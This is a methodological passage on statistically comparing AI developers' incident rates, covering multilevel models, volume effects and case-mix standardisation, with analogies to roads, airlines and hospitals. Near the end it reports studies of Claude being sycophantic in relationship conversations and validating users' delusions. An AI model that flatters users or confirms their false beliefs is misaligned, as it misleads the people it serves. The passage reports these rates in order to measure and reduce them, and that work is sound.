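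There is little evidence on how overdispersed AI incident counts are. Abraham and colleagues analysed monthly counts with a mean of 0.62 and a variance of 0.75, and found that a negative binomial model hardly improved on a Poisson model. But with counts this small, overdispersion would barely show. A negative binomial with the same mean and φ = 3 has a variance of 0.62 + 0.62²/3 ≈ 0.75, which matches the variance they observed. Their result therefore does not show that incident counts for a developer with hundreds of incidents a year would follow a Poisson distribution.

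A negative binomial count is a Poisson count whose rate varies from period to period according to a gamma distribution. It therefore models the same variation as v_jt, so an analyst with one count per developer and quarter should include only one of them. The airport model uses the negative binomial, with φ = 2.99, which corresponds to a variance of about 0.4 in the yearly log rates. Its airport effects have a standard deviation of 1.05 on the log scale, or a variance of 1.10. The persistent share for airports is therefore roughly three quarters, although part of this may reflect airport size, because incursions rise less than proportionally with traffic.

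With v_jt in the model, the weight on a developer's own record over T periods is roughly

var(u) / (var(u) + var(v)/T + 1/incidents)

on the log scale. The last term is Poisson chance, which shrinks with every incident, whereas the middle term shrinks only with more periods. With the earlier values of 0.09 and 0.16, a developer with 400 incidents in a single quarter gets a weight of 0.36. A developer with only 40 incidents, spread over eight quarters, gets 0.67.

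### What the developer effect contains

The developer effect includes all lasting differences between developers that the model's other terms leave out. *Modeling the volume-effectiveness relationship in the case of hip fracture treatment* gives three reasons why hospitals' results differ: chance, the patients they treat and the effectiveness of their care. A multilevel model accounts for chance, but its hospital effect still combines the effectiveness of care with any differences in patients that the analyst has not measured.

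For AI developers, the effect includes safety practices, such as testing before release and fixing faults quickly, but also unmeasured case mix, reporting habits and any lasting error in the exposure estimate. If two developers are equally safe, but 10% of one's incidents reach the databases and only 5% of the other's do, the first developer's u will be 0.69 higher. More years of data would make the analyst more confident that this difference lasts but wouldn't identify its cause.

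Allmendinger and colleagues assign incidents to deployers as well as providers, so a company that runs another firm's chatbot on its website is assigned incidents involving that chatbot. An analyst estimating developer effects should keep only the incidents in which the company provided the system, because otherwise u_j also reflects how the company uses other firms' products.

### Adding safety practices to the model

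If analysts know which developers have outside audits, they can add this as a developer-level predictor:

log(mean count_jt) = log(exposure_jt) + a + b × audit_j + u_j + v_jt

Here audit_j is 1 for developers with audits and 0 for the others. If b is −0.22, audited developers have incident rates about 20% lower than unaudited ones. The developer effect u now covers only the differences between developers that audits do not explain. If var(u) falls from 0.09 to 0.06 when audits are added to the model, audits account for a third of the lasting variation between developers. The estimate for an audited developer with little exposure also now shrinks towards the average for audited developers, which partly addresses the concern about exchangeability.

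Safeguards and published safety frameworks can be added to the model as predictors in the same way. If a developer adopts a practice midway, the predictor's value can change from one period to the next. The disclosures that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to 1,901 incidents might supply such predictors. A written policy is a weaker measure than evidence that staff follow it. A practice that every developer has cannot explain why their rates differ. The small number of developers also limits how many predictors a model can support.

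A practice can change both how many incidents occur and how many are reported, so even a precise coefficient would not show what the practice achieves. Kolomiiets notes a similar problem at airports, where surveillance equipment prevents incursions but also detects minor ones that would otherwise go unrecorded. Suppose better monitoring cuts a developer's true incident rate by 30% but raises the reporting probability from 10% to 15%. The recorded rate is multiplied by 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, so it rises by 5% and the monitoring looks slightly harmful.

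The timing of an audit can also mislead, because a developer may commission one in response to having many incidents. Airfield "hot spots" pose the same difficulty, since officials designate them partly in response to past incursions. Kolomiiets planned to address this by using the previous year's number of hot spots, but the data were not available, so the airport study has no estimate of how much hot spots or runway layout explain.

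### Multilevel models of AI test results

Researchers already use multilevel models to analyse tests of AI systems, which is easier than comparing incidents because the tester knows how many attempts each system made and records every failure. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework for this released by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. A test answer is right or wrong, so the framework uses the binomial distribution where an incident model would use the Poisson. It groups answers by benchmark and benchmarks by broader domain, such as coding, and shrinks the estimates at each level towards the level above.

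In one example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Its average over all the questions is 78%, which is high mostly because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES gives the two domains similar influence and puts overall performance about midway between them. Luettgau and colleagues also compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the two benchmarks where ordinary significance tests had found a difference, their multilevel model found it too. This is expected with hundreds or thousands of questions per benchmark, because the model shrinks estimates based on that much data very little.

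Overdispersion matters more when testers study agents. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI assistants, models tended to pass a task on every attempt or fail it on every attempt. Luettgau and colleagues therefore used a beta-binomial model, which fitted the results better than a plain binomial. It lets the success rate vary between tasks, much as the negative binomial lets an incident rate vary between periods. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found similar overdispersion in a mathematics test and an agent benchmark. Accounting for it hardly changed the agents' ranking, but it showed that standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty.

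A follow-up study, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared HiBayES with three simpler ways to calculate uncertainty. With less agent data, the multilevel estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times as stable as those from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. Partial pooling cannot make up for very sparse data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) pooled results across laboratory tasks and estimated that access to language models made novices 1.32 times as likely to succeed, but the 95% interval ran from 0.69 to 2.35.

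Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, calculate a reliability measure very close to the persistent share. They divide the lasting variance between models by that variance plus the noise that can change the models' ranking. Some of this noise comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions. Across nine benchmarks, the reliability of rankings was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. Adding tasks cannot remove the noise from scaffolds, just as adding incidents from one quarter cannot remove v_jt. On Online-Mind2Web, a web browsing benchmark, even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking only from 0.148 to 0.153.

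## Does the incident rate change as deployment grows?

With an offset alone, a developer's expected rate stays the same however much it grows. A volume term drops that assumption. If x_jt is the logarithm of developer j's deployment volume in period t, the model becomes

log(mean count_jt) = log(exposure_jt) + a + g × x_jt + u_j + v_jt

When volume and exposure are the same quantity, the expected count is proportional to exposure^(1+g), so g = 0 gives the same model as a plain offset. If g is −0.3, doubling a developer's use multiplies its expected incidents by 2^0.7 = 1.62 and its rate by 0.81. If g is +0.3, doubling use multiplies expected incidents by 2.46 and the rate by 1.23.

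Volume and exposure can also be different quantities. If the incidents are dangerous answers about drug doses, the exposure is the number of conversations about drug doses. The volume might be the developer's total number of conversations, if the analyst suspects that a large company can afford more safety staff or attracts more attackers.

### Growing and being large

Three invented developers each double in size between one year and the next:

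| Developer | Exposure | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 → 2 | 8 → 20 | 8 → 10 |
| Medium | 4 → 8 | 16 → 40 | 4 → 5 |
| Large | 16 → 32 | 32 → 80 | 2 → 2.5 |

Every developer's incident rate rises by a quarter as its deployment volume doubles. The within-developer slope is the change in log rate divided by the change in log volume, or 0.22 / 0.69 = +0.32. But the medium developer has four times the volume of the small one and half its rate, and the large developer differs from the medium one by the same factors, so the between-developer slope is −0.69 / 1.39 = −0.50.

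An analyst who fits one line through all six points gets a slope of −0.43 and would conclude that growth makes developers safer, although all three became more dangerous as they grew. The pooled slope is an average of the other two slopes, weighted by how much volume varies in each way. On a scale where each doubling of volume counts as one step, the six points lie at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their squared distances from the overall mean add up to 17.5, of which 16 comes from differences between developers and only 1.5 from growth:

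pooled slope = (16 × −0.50 + 1.5 × 0.32) / 17.5 = −0.43

The pooled slope will mostly reflect differences between developers whenever their deployment volumes differ far more than any one developer's volume grows during the study. Mistaking it for the within-developer slope matters for forecasts. If every developer's deployment volume grew tenfold, the pooled slope would predict 3.7 times as many incidents, while the within-developer slope would predict 21 times as many.

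The multilevel model can estimate both slopes at once:

log(mean count_jt) = log(exposure_jt) + a + g_W × (x_jt − mean x_j) + g_B × mean x_j + u_j + v_jt

Mean x_j is developer j's average log volume over all periods, so x_jt − mean x_j is how far the developer is above or below its usual size. We need g_W to predict what happens when existing developers expand, and g_B to estimate an unfamiliar developer's rate from its size.

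A model with a single volume term and random developer effects blends the two slopes because it assumes that the developer effects u_j are unrelated to volume. If that were true, comparing developers and following their growth would estimate the same slope, and averaging the two estimates would make the result more precise. The weights in that average depend on the persistent share, which is the fraction of the variation in underlying rates that lasts. With two periods per developer and counts large enough to ignore Poisson variation, the model would give the three developers above a slope of −0.32 if the persistent share were 0.5 and +0.03 if it were 0.9, and neither figure is the slope for growth or for size.

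The solution comes from Mundlak (1978), in *On the Pooling of Time Series and Cross Section Data*. Econometricians had treated developer-like effects as either fixed constants or random draws, with a different estimator for each, and Mundlak objected to the distinction, as Lee, in *On the Issues of Fixed Effects vs. Random Effects Econometric Models*, recounts. Mundlak kept the random effects but added each group's average as a predictor. A post on the blog of Stata, a statistical software package, writes the regression as

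outcome = β × x_jt + θ × mean x_j + remaining terms

The coefficient β is the within slope, and θ, the between slope minus the within slope, is −0.82 for the three developers. Testing whether θ is zero shows whether a single slope is enough. With few developers, the test can easily miss a real difference, so keeping both terms is safer.

Giving each developer its own fixed constant also yields the within slope, but makes it impossible to estimate the between slope. The choice between fixed and random effects can change a study's result. In *Measuring the volume outcome relation for complex hospital surgery* (2016), for example, busier hospitals appeared safer with random effects but not with fixed effects.

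### Why volume and rates move together

A negative between slope could arise because safer developers attract more users. The large developer in the example may have grown large because its rate was only 2, in which case making the small developer sixteen times bigger would not make it safer. The same reverse causation can affect the within slope if a developer improves its safeguards and this attracts more users.

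Growth also coincides with new models and new kinds of use. If a release doubles a chatbot's users and introduces a new fault in the same quarter, the volume term will include the fault's effect. Growth may bring in less careful users. A forecaster wants to include their effect, since the next round of growth will probably bring in more of them, but an analyst who wants to know whether the same conversation becomes riskier on a more popular system has to adjust for them.

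Incidents can also reduce later use. Suppose a developer's incident rate is usually 4, regardless of its size. In one quarter, with 10 units of exposure, its rate happens to be 6. The publicity drives away half its users, and in the next quarter it has 5 units of exposure and a rate of 4 again. Its rate was higher when it was larger, so its within slope is log(6/4) / log(10/5) = +0.58, which wrongly suggests that growth raises the rate. If a rate that is low by chance attracts users, the bias is also positive, because the rate returns to normal as the developer grows. If users leave in the same quarter as the incidents, the bias is negative, because that quarter combines a high rate with low volume.

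Quarterly totals don't show the order of these events. *A General Framework for Estimating Volume-Outcome Associations from Longitudinal Data* (French and colleagues, 2012) treats a surgical record as a marked point process, which is a series of events in time, here individual operations, each with an outcome. For an AI developer, the events could be conversations and the outcome could be whether an incident followed. The analyst can then calculate volume at any moment from earlier events alone, and can check whether incidents come before a fall in the number of conversations. Developers have the records needed for this analysis, but outsiders usually have only totals.

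### Lagged volume, period effects and sudden changes in access

The simplest remedy for reverse causation is to use earlier volume. *Surgeons' Volume-Outcome Relationship for Lobectomies and Wedge Resections for Cancer* counts each surgeon's operations in the six months before each date. It criticises earlier studies for using a surgeon's total operations over a whole period to predict outcomes within that period, which credited surgeons with experience they did not yet have. An analyst of AI incidents could similarly use the previous quarter's volume in the volume term and keep the current quarter's exposure in the offset.

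Lagging volume by one quarter prevents incidents from affecting the volume used to explain them, but it assumes that nothing else links last quarter's volume to this quarter's incidents. A developer that has been safe for years may have attracted its users years ago, and a one-quarter lag does not remove that link. Lagging also does not fully remove the bias from users who leave after a bad quarter, because the within slope compares each quarter with the developer's average volume, which includes the later quarters after those users left. More quarters of data reduce this bias.

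Period effects, like the year effects in the airport model, account for changes that affect all developers at once. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990), a study of airline safety, describes one from the mid-1980s, when new software began automatically reporting aircraft that flew too close together. Reported near collisions seemed to rise even though flying had not become more dangerous. Year effects absorb this rise if the software affected all airlines equally.

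A model can separate the effect of growth from the effect of time only if developers grow at different speeds. The three invented developers all doubled their deployment in the same year, so a year effect that raised every rate by 25% would fit their records as well as a within-developer slope of +0.32. If the large developer had not grown, a 25% rise in its rate would point to something that affected the whole industry, while an unchanged rate would point to growth as the reason the other two developers' rates rose.

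Industry totals cannot separate the effect of growing use from the effect of better models. If incidents are proportional to use raised to some power, that power equals the growth in log incidents divided by the growth in log use. It is 0.46 for Mengesha and colleagues' self-harm estimates and 0.45 for the insurance study's indices. These values are strikingly close, but models also improved during both periods, and neither calculation includes a developer whose use stayed flat.

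Sudden changes in access can provide better evidence if their causes are unrelated to safety. *Does practice make perfect*, a study of heart bypass operations in Florida from 1994 to 2003, addresses the problem that better surgeons attract more patients. It uses the departure of a colleague, such as through retirement, as an outside influence on how many operations the remaining surgeons perform.

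For chatbots, the equivalent could be a competitor that closes for financial reasons. If its former users raise another developer's volume by 20%, and that developer's rate rises by 4% compared with developers that gained none of them, the slope is log(1.04) / log(1.20) = +0.22. This estimate assumes the closure affects the rate only by adding volume. If the competitor specialised in companions for lonely teenagers, its users would bring different risks. A new free plan has the same drawback, since free users may differ from paying ones. A ban that follows a scandal is worse, because the incidents caused the change in volume.

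### How errors in exposure create a false slope

Errors in exposure can make growth look safe even when volume has no effect, because the same figure serves as both denominator and predictor.

The size of the false slope follows from a short calculation. Let X be the true log exposure and e an error unrelated to it, so the recorded log exposure is X + e. If the true slope is g, the log count is a constant plus (1 + g)X, apart from chance. Regressing the recorded log rate on the recorded log exposure then gives, on average,

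recorded slope = (1 + g) × r − 1, where r = var(X) / (var(X) + var(e))

Here r is the reliability of the exposure figures. If the figures are perfect, r is 1 and the recorded slope equals the true slope, g. If volume has no effect on the incident rate, g is 0 and the recorded slope is r − 1, which is negative whenever the figures contain any error.

Mengesha and colleagues' margin of error for chatbot exposure, a factor of 1.5, corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.21 on the log scale. If developers double in size in a year and each year's exposure figure has an independent error of this size, r for the within slope is 0.85. A true slope of zero would then be estimated as −0.15, and the example's true slope of +0.32 as only +0.12. The between slope is barely affected, because developers' differences in size are much larger than the errors.

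By contrast, proportional errors that stay the same every year cancel out of the within slope but can distort the between slope.

*Can a safety-in-numbers effect and a hazard-in-numbers effect co-exist* (Elvik, 2013) uses random numbers to demonstrate a related problem. "Safety in numbers" is the road researchers' term for accidents increasing less than proportionally with traffic. Elvik randomly generated the numbers of pedestrians, vehicles and accidents at 159 imaginary crossings, each independently of the others. Accidents per pedestrian still fell steeply as pedestrians per vehicle rose, because the number of pedestrians was the denominator of the first ratio and the numerator of the second. An analyst who plotted incidents per message against messages per user would get the same effect.

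Elvik also plotted accidents per pedestrian against the plain number of pedestrians and found a weaker decline, which he regards as an artefact too. But the simulated accidents do not increase with the number of pedestrians, so the risk per pedestrian in these data does fall. The simulation is a better model of exposure figures that don't measure real exposure. If developers' published user numbers were unrelated to real use, incident rates calculated from them would show the same decline.

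*Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026), a study of crashes on Ohio's roads, includes a larger simulation. It generated artificial roads on which crashes grew with traffic to the power 0.70, hid the traffic figures for 70% of them, and tried two ways to fill the gaps. The first method predicted the missing traffic from each road's other features and then treated the predictions as observed data. It estimated the power at 0.39, with a narrow interval that excluded the true value. The second method estimated the power at 0.701 by modeling traffic and crashes together, so that each road's crash count also helped to estimate its traffic.

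AI researchers could likewise treat true exposure as an unknown and estimate it together with the incident rates. But they would need some reliable exposure figures to base the estimates on. The Ohio study had traffic measurements for 128,021 real stretches of road, while no comparable set of AI developers has published exact usage.

### Crashes and traffic

Road researchers have estimated volume effects for decades. *Exposure and accident rate*, by the road-safety researcher Ezra Hauer, points out that accidents rarely rise in a straight line with exposure, so a road's accident rate changes with its traffic. A lower rate on a busier road therefore does not show that its design is better, and a falling incident rate at a growing AI company likewise does not show that its safeguards have improved.

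Hauer's method begins with a formula for the crashes to expect on a road of a given type:

μ = α × traffic^β

It then combines this expectation with the road's own count y:

estimate = w × μ + (1 − w) × y, where w = 1 / (1 + μ/φ)

Here φ is the overdispersion parameter of the negative binomial model. In an example from *Beyond Empirical Bayes*, similar roads average 4 crashes a year, one road had 12, and φ is 5. The weight w on the average for similar roads is 5/9, so the estimate for this road is about 7.6 crashes. Hauer, Harwood and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Safety by the Empirical Bayes Method*, recommend this approach because it makes estimates more precise and corrects for regression to the mean.

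This is the gamma-Poisson shrinkage described earlier, except that each road's estimate moves towards the average for roads with similar traffic. An analyst could likewise shrink a small AI developer's rate towards the typical rate for small developers. But comparing developers only with others of their size would hide any real safety advantage that large ones have, such as bigger safety teams, and a customer choosing between two chatbots would want to count that advantage.

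The Ohio study estimated the powers from 2.9 million crashes between 2013 and 2025. They ranged from 0.49 on interstates and local roads to 0.70 on arterial roads, so a road with twice the traffic had 40% to 62% more crashes. A simpler model, with one power for all road types and crashes proportional to road length, predicted about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many crashes as occurred on the busiest roads. AI researchers could run the same check by comparing predicted and actual incidents separately for large and small developers.

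These powers may be weak evidence about growth, for two reasons. First, the Ohio study has one total per road for the whole period, so all its evidence comes from differences between roads. Crashes in that study grew with the length of a stretch of road only to the power 0.69, so longer stretches had fewer crashes per mile. This is probably because long stretches tend to be quiet rural roads with few junctions, and similar unmeasured differences could have lowered the power for traffic. Second, drivers slow down and take more care in heavy traffic, and nothing similar happens when more people use a chatbot.

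Estimates from other studies vary widely. *Exploring factors influencing the strength of the safety-in-numbers effect* (Elvik, 2017) collected powers between 0.07 and 0.79 for pedestrians and between −0.32 and 1.62 for motor vehicles. An updated review, *Safety-in-numbers* (2019), found that accidents rose less than proportionally with traffic in nearly all studies. But almost all of those studies compared different places at one time, so they cannot establish that more traffic causes the lower risk.

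Cycling in New York suggests that total incidents can fall even as volume grows over time. According to the figures Elvik cites, yearly trips rose from 55 million in 2000 to 153 million in 2014, while cyclists killed or seriously injured per million trips fell from 8.34 to 2.35. Total deaths and serious injuries therefore fell by about a fifth even though cycling nearly tripled. The powers that Elvik collected for cyclists are all positive, so they would all predict a rise in the total. Better cycle lanes or less car traffic may explain part of the fall, but the figures cover neither.

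Accidents can also depend on the volume of more than one kind of traffic. At 159 crossings in Oslo, Elvik found that accidents related to the crossing grew with pedestrian volume to the power 0.76 and with vehicle volume to the power 0.53. Each power is below one, but their sum is 1.29, so doubling both volumes multiplies these accidents by 2.45 and raises the risk per road user. AI incidents that involve attackers could follow the same pattern. They might grow less than proportionally with users if the number of attackers stays constant, but the incident rate could still rise if a popular system attracts more of both.

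### Airlines with more experience

Airlines resemble AI developers more than roads do, because airlines are companies that choose how much to spend on safety. Rose studied accidents at 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986, using a Poisson model with the number of departures as exposure. Accidents were events with deaths, serious injuries or substantial damage to the aircraft. The model's predictors included each airline's experience, measured as the total distance it had ever flown, but not its current volume.

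Total use to date suits a theory that developers learn from experience, since a company keeps its lessons even when it shrinks, while current use suits a theory that popularity attracts attackers or overloads the safety staff. The two measures are almost impossible to tell apart for a developer whose use doubles every year. Its total use is always about twice the current year's use, so the logarithms of the two differ only by a constant.

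Rose's estimates for an additional 2.5 billion miles of experience differ greatly between outcomes:

| Outcome | Comparison | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents | Between and within airlines | −10% |
| All accidents | Within airlines | −1% |
| Fatal accidents | Between and within airlines | −46% |
| Near misses | Within airlines | −63% |

For all accidents, neither estimate is distinguishable from zero. The 95% interval for the comparison within airlines runs from a fall of 16% to a rise of about 15%, which is compatible with a moderate effect in either direction. Fatal accidents show a statistically significant decline, but there was only about one per six years of an airline's record, and the estimate includes differences between airlines as well as changes over time. Rose also found no clear difference in accident rates between small, medium and large airlines.

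The data on near misses, which aviation calls incidents, suggest the most learning but are the least reliable. They cover only 1981 to 1986, and Rose warns that safety-conscious airlines may report more near misses. International flights had at least 95% fewer reported near misses than comparable domestic flights, despite a 35% higher accident risk. Rose suspects that airlines left many foreign near misses unreported. If reporting also changed as airlines gained experience, part of the 63% decline would reflect that change rather than safer flying.

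Differences between companies can be much larger than the changes within each company over time. Rose found that airlines whose average flight was 350 miles longer had 28% more accidents per departure, but this effect almost vanished when each airline was compared only with its own past. Flight length may therefore have reflected other features of an airline's routes, and an airline that lengthened its flights would not necessarily have become more dangerous.

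Rose's main result also supports the suspicion that money confounds the relationship between volume and safety. When an airline's operating margin rose by 7.6 percentage points, its accident rate was about 7% lower the following year. The association was stronger when Rose compared airlines with their own past, so it is harder to explain by some airlines having better managers. It was strongest among small airlines, and large ones showed no clear effect on accidents. If AI developers behave similarly, a small developer whose finances improve as it grows could become safer because of the money, and the estimated effect of volume would include that improvement unless the model also accounted for finances.

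## How should differences in users and tasks be adjusted for?

A developer can be safer than its rival at every task and still have a much higher incident rate. In this invented example, both developers have 100 million conversations:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Office conversations | 50 million | 90 million |
| Incidents per million office conversations | 0.8 | 1 |
| Emotional-support conversations | 50 million | 10 million |
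| Incidents per million emotional-support conversations | 16 | 20 |
| All incidents | 840 | 290 |
| Crude rate per million | 8.4 | 2.9 |

A's incident rate is 20% lower than B's for both office work and emotional support. But A's crude rate, which ignores the kind of use, is almost three times B's, because half of A's conversations are of a kind that goes wrong twenty times as often as the other.

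### How case mix differs between developers

A chatbot's case mix includes the topics people raise, their ages and languages, and how many of them are in distress. For an agent, it also includes which tools it has and how much it may do without asking, since an agent that can delete files can do more damage than one that only drafts text. The share of users who are hostile also varies.

The risk differs greatly between topics. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. About 8% of conversations about relationships had at least moderate potential for this, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of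 all use. Actual harm was much rarer but followed a similar pattern across topics.

The share of conversations on these topics also differs between developers. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified about a million messages and found that 4.2% concerned programming, 1.9% relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% games and roleplay. They contrast the 4.2% with 33% for Claude, but the Claude figure covers only work-related conversations. About 27% of ChatGPT messages were for work in June 2025, so programming could have been at most about 16% of work messages, which narrows the gap with Claude but doesn't close it.

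A comparison with one classification for every developer comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. *State of AI* (2026) reports these shares of each developer's tokens on the service in 2025:

| Developer | Use on OpenRouter |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Programming and technology, over 80% |
| OpenAI | Programming 29%, technology 29% (late 2025) |
| Google | Programming about 18% (late 2025), with much translation, science and general knowledge |
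| Qwen | Programming, 40–60% |
| DeepSeek | Roleplay, casual chat and entertainment, often over two thirds |

Token shares overstate programming's share of requests, because programming requests are three to four times as long as general ones. If they are four times as long, a developer with 80% of its tokens in programming has half of its requests in programming. OpenRouter's customers also differ from the people who use each developer's own app, so an analyst needs a separate case mix for each product.

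Case mix also changes over time. Chatterji and colleagues found that the non-work share of ChatGPT messages rose from 53% to 73% in the year to June 2025. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On OpenRouter, people used xAI's models overwhelmingly for programming until late November 2025, when roleplay and other uses grew. *State of AI* links the change to xAI giving a model away through consumer apps. A model of quarterly incidents therefore needs case-mix data for each quarter.

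Age and language are harder to compare. People under 26 sent nearly half of the ChatGPT messages that Chatterji and colleagues attributed to adults. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share from people over 35 has since grown in almost every country. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that more than half of ChatGPT's users now mainly use a language other than English. By contrast, 83% of OpenRouter's tokens were in English. If a developer tests its safeguards mostly in English, this difference in language could affect its incident rate.

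Even for one product, the estimated case mix depends on the data source. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analysed Australian conversations from WildChat, a public collection that users agreed to share. Self-expression made up 41% of the non-work conversations, compared with 11% in OpenAI's worldwide data. The difference is probably because people who contribute to WildChat use chatbots differently from most ChatGPT users. Australians are unlikely to be unusual enough to explain it, since *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of four other countries, found that the share of personal use ranged only from 55% in Nigeria to 64% in Brazil.

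### Direct standardisation

Direct standardisation applies each developer's own incident rates to one shared mix of uses:

standardised rate = sum over kinds of use of (share in the shared mix × developer's rate)

The shared mix can be the two developers' combined use, which is 70% office work and 30% emotional support. This gives

A: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 16 = 5.36

B: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.70

The quotient is 0.80, which is correct. Any other mix would give the same quotient, because A is 20% safer at both tasks.

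The choice of mix can change which developer looks better when each has the lower rate for a different kind of task. If A's rates were 0.5 for office work and 24 for emotional support, its overall rate would be higher than B's at the combined mix (7.55 against 6.70) but lower at a mix with 95% office work (1.68 against 1.95). An employer buying a writing assistant should use a mix that resembles its own staff's work, while a regulator might prefer the mix for the whole country.

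### The observed-to-expected ratio

Indirect standardisation does the reverse and applies one shared set of incident rates to each developer's own mix:

expected incidents = sum over kinds of use of (developer's exposure × shared rate)

observed-to-expected ratio = observed incidents / expected incidents

Hospitals calculate expected deaths this way. In an example from *Hospital Standardized Mortality Ratio*, men aged 60 to 64 with pneumonia have a 3% risk of dying in an average hospital, so a hospital that admits 200 of them should expect six deaths.

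For the two developers, the pooled rates are 130 incidents in 140 million office conversations, or 0.93 per million, and 1,000 in 60 million emotional-support conversations, or 16.7. The ratios are therefore

A: 840 / (50 × 0.93 + 50 × 16.7) = 840 / 880 = 0.95

B: 290 / (90 × 0.93 + 10 × 16.7) = 290 / 250 = 1.16

A has 5% fewer incidents than an average developer would have with A's users, and B has 16% more than an average developer would have with B's users. Both statements are correct, but dividing the two ratios gives 0.82 instead of 0.80 because each ratio is based on a different group of users.

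The error arises here because A, the safer developer, handles most of the emotional-support conversations, which lowers the pooled rate for that task. Emotional support therefore looks 18 times as risky as office work, although it is 20 times as risky at each developer. If the shared rates were 1 and 20, the ratios would be 0.80 and 1.00, and their quotient would be exact.

A developer's size affects its ratio too. If A had ten times as many conversations of both kinds, its ratio would rise from 0.95 to 0.99 although its systems were as safe as before, because its own incident rates would dominate the pooled rates. A large developer can therefore look average even if its incident rates differ from those of other developers.

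The ratios can even rank developers in the wrong order. *Direct risk standardisation* (Nicholl, Jacques and Campbell, 2013) gives an example of two hospitals that both have death rates of 80% for high-risk patients and 20% for low-risk ones, compared with national rates of 90% and 10%. The hospital with 40% high-risk patients has a ratio of 1.05, and the hospital with 30% has a ratio of 1.12. If the first hospital's death rates were 5% higher in both groups, its ratio would be 1.10, so the worse hospital would still look better. This breaks two of the five requirements for a fair measure in *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* (Roessler, Schmitt and Schoffer, 2021): equally good hospitals should get equal ratings, and a clearly better hospital should get a better one.

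The distortion may be small. Nicholl and colleagues found that observed-to-expected ratios closely matched a directly standardised measure for 6 million admissions to 146 English hospitals. However, general hospitals treat fairly similar patients, whereas one AI developer may serve mostly programmers and another mostly people looking for roleplay.

The ratio is popular because it requires less data. It uses each developer's exposure by kind of use but only its total number of incidents. This helps because a small developer may have too few incidents to calculate a rate for each kind of use.

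### Regression adjustment

A multilevel model can adjust for case mix by counting incidents separately for each kind of use k:

log(mean count_jkt) = log(exposure_jkt) + a + c_k + u_j + v_jt

The coefficient c_k is the log of the risk of that kind of use relative to a baseline. With office work as the baseline, c for emotional support is log(20) = 3.00, and the difference between the developer effects of A and B is log(0.8) = −0.22, apart from shrinkage. The model can include age, language and available tools at the same time, whereas a table split by all of them would have mostly empty cells.

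The fitted model can then predict the incident rate for any mix of users at any developer. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015) uses such predictions to standardise hospital death rates directly. This is an alternative to the indirect method of Medicare, the US public insurer, which divides the number of deaths a model predicts by the number expected. The direct method requires predicting how patients would have fared at hospitals that never treated them. *Doubly Robust Nonparametric Efficient Estimation for Provider Evaluation* (2024) therefore treats the comparison as a causal question about what would have happened to the same patients elsewhere.

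As with volume, a model with random developer effects assumes they are unrelated to the predictors. If developers with many emotional-support users also have weak safeguards, the estimated effect of emotional support may include some of the harm from weak safeguards. Mundlak's method of adding each developer's average mix as a predictor corrects the task coefficients. But the coefficient on the average then includes some of the difference in safety between developers, so the analyst has to add that part back before comparing developers.

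### What to leave unadjusted

An analyst should adjust for differences in users and their tasks, but not for how developers respond to those differences. Adjusting for developers' responses would remove the differences in safety that the comparison should measure.

Refusals are a simple example. Two developers each receive 10 million risky requests, and an answered request leads to harm 20 times in a million. One developer answers everything and has 200 incidents. The other refuses half and has 100. Per request, the second developer's rate is half the first's, but per answered request the two rates are equal. Refused requests therefore belong in the denominator. (If a refusal itself causes harm, for instance by leaving someone in a crisis without help, it also belongs in the incident count.)

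The timing of a variable helps show whether to adjust for it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of conversations where people asked for personal guidance but 25% of those about relationships. The user chooses the topic, so it is part of the case mix. Claude was also sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% where the user did not. Pushback comes after Claude's reply and depends partly on it, so adjusting for pushback could hide a difference between good and bad replies.

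Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations about relationships. Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in a test that continued real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. Anthropic cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because the models also differed in other ways. A comparison of developers should count the whole improvement, so it should not adjust for model version.

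The analyst can classify conversations by their opening message to avoid using information from after the AI's first reply. *Who's in Charge?* found that many users built on false beliefs as Claude validated them. A classifier applied to the whole conversation might label such a case "user with delusions", and adjusting for that label could hide a problem that the developer's system made worse. The opening message is still an imperfect guide, since an earlier conversation may have encouraged the belief.

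Adjusting for users' ages can hide the effect of an age check. Suppose two developers each attract 90 million conversations from adults, with 1 incident per million, and 10 million from minors, with 10 per million. Each would expect 190 incidents. One then introduces an age check that turns away 80% of the minors' conversations, and its expected incidents fall to 110. After adjusting for age, the two developers would still look equally safe. That is correct for a conversation with a given user, but it leaves out the 80 incidents the developer avoided. If all the minors it turned away moved to the other developer, however, that developer's incidents would rise to 270 and the total would still be 380.

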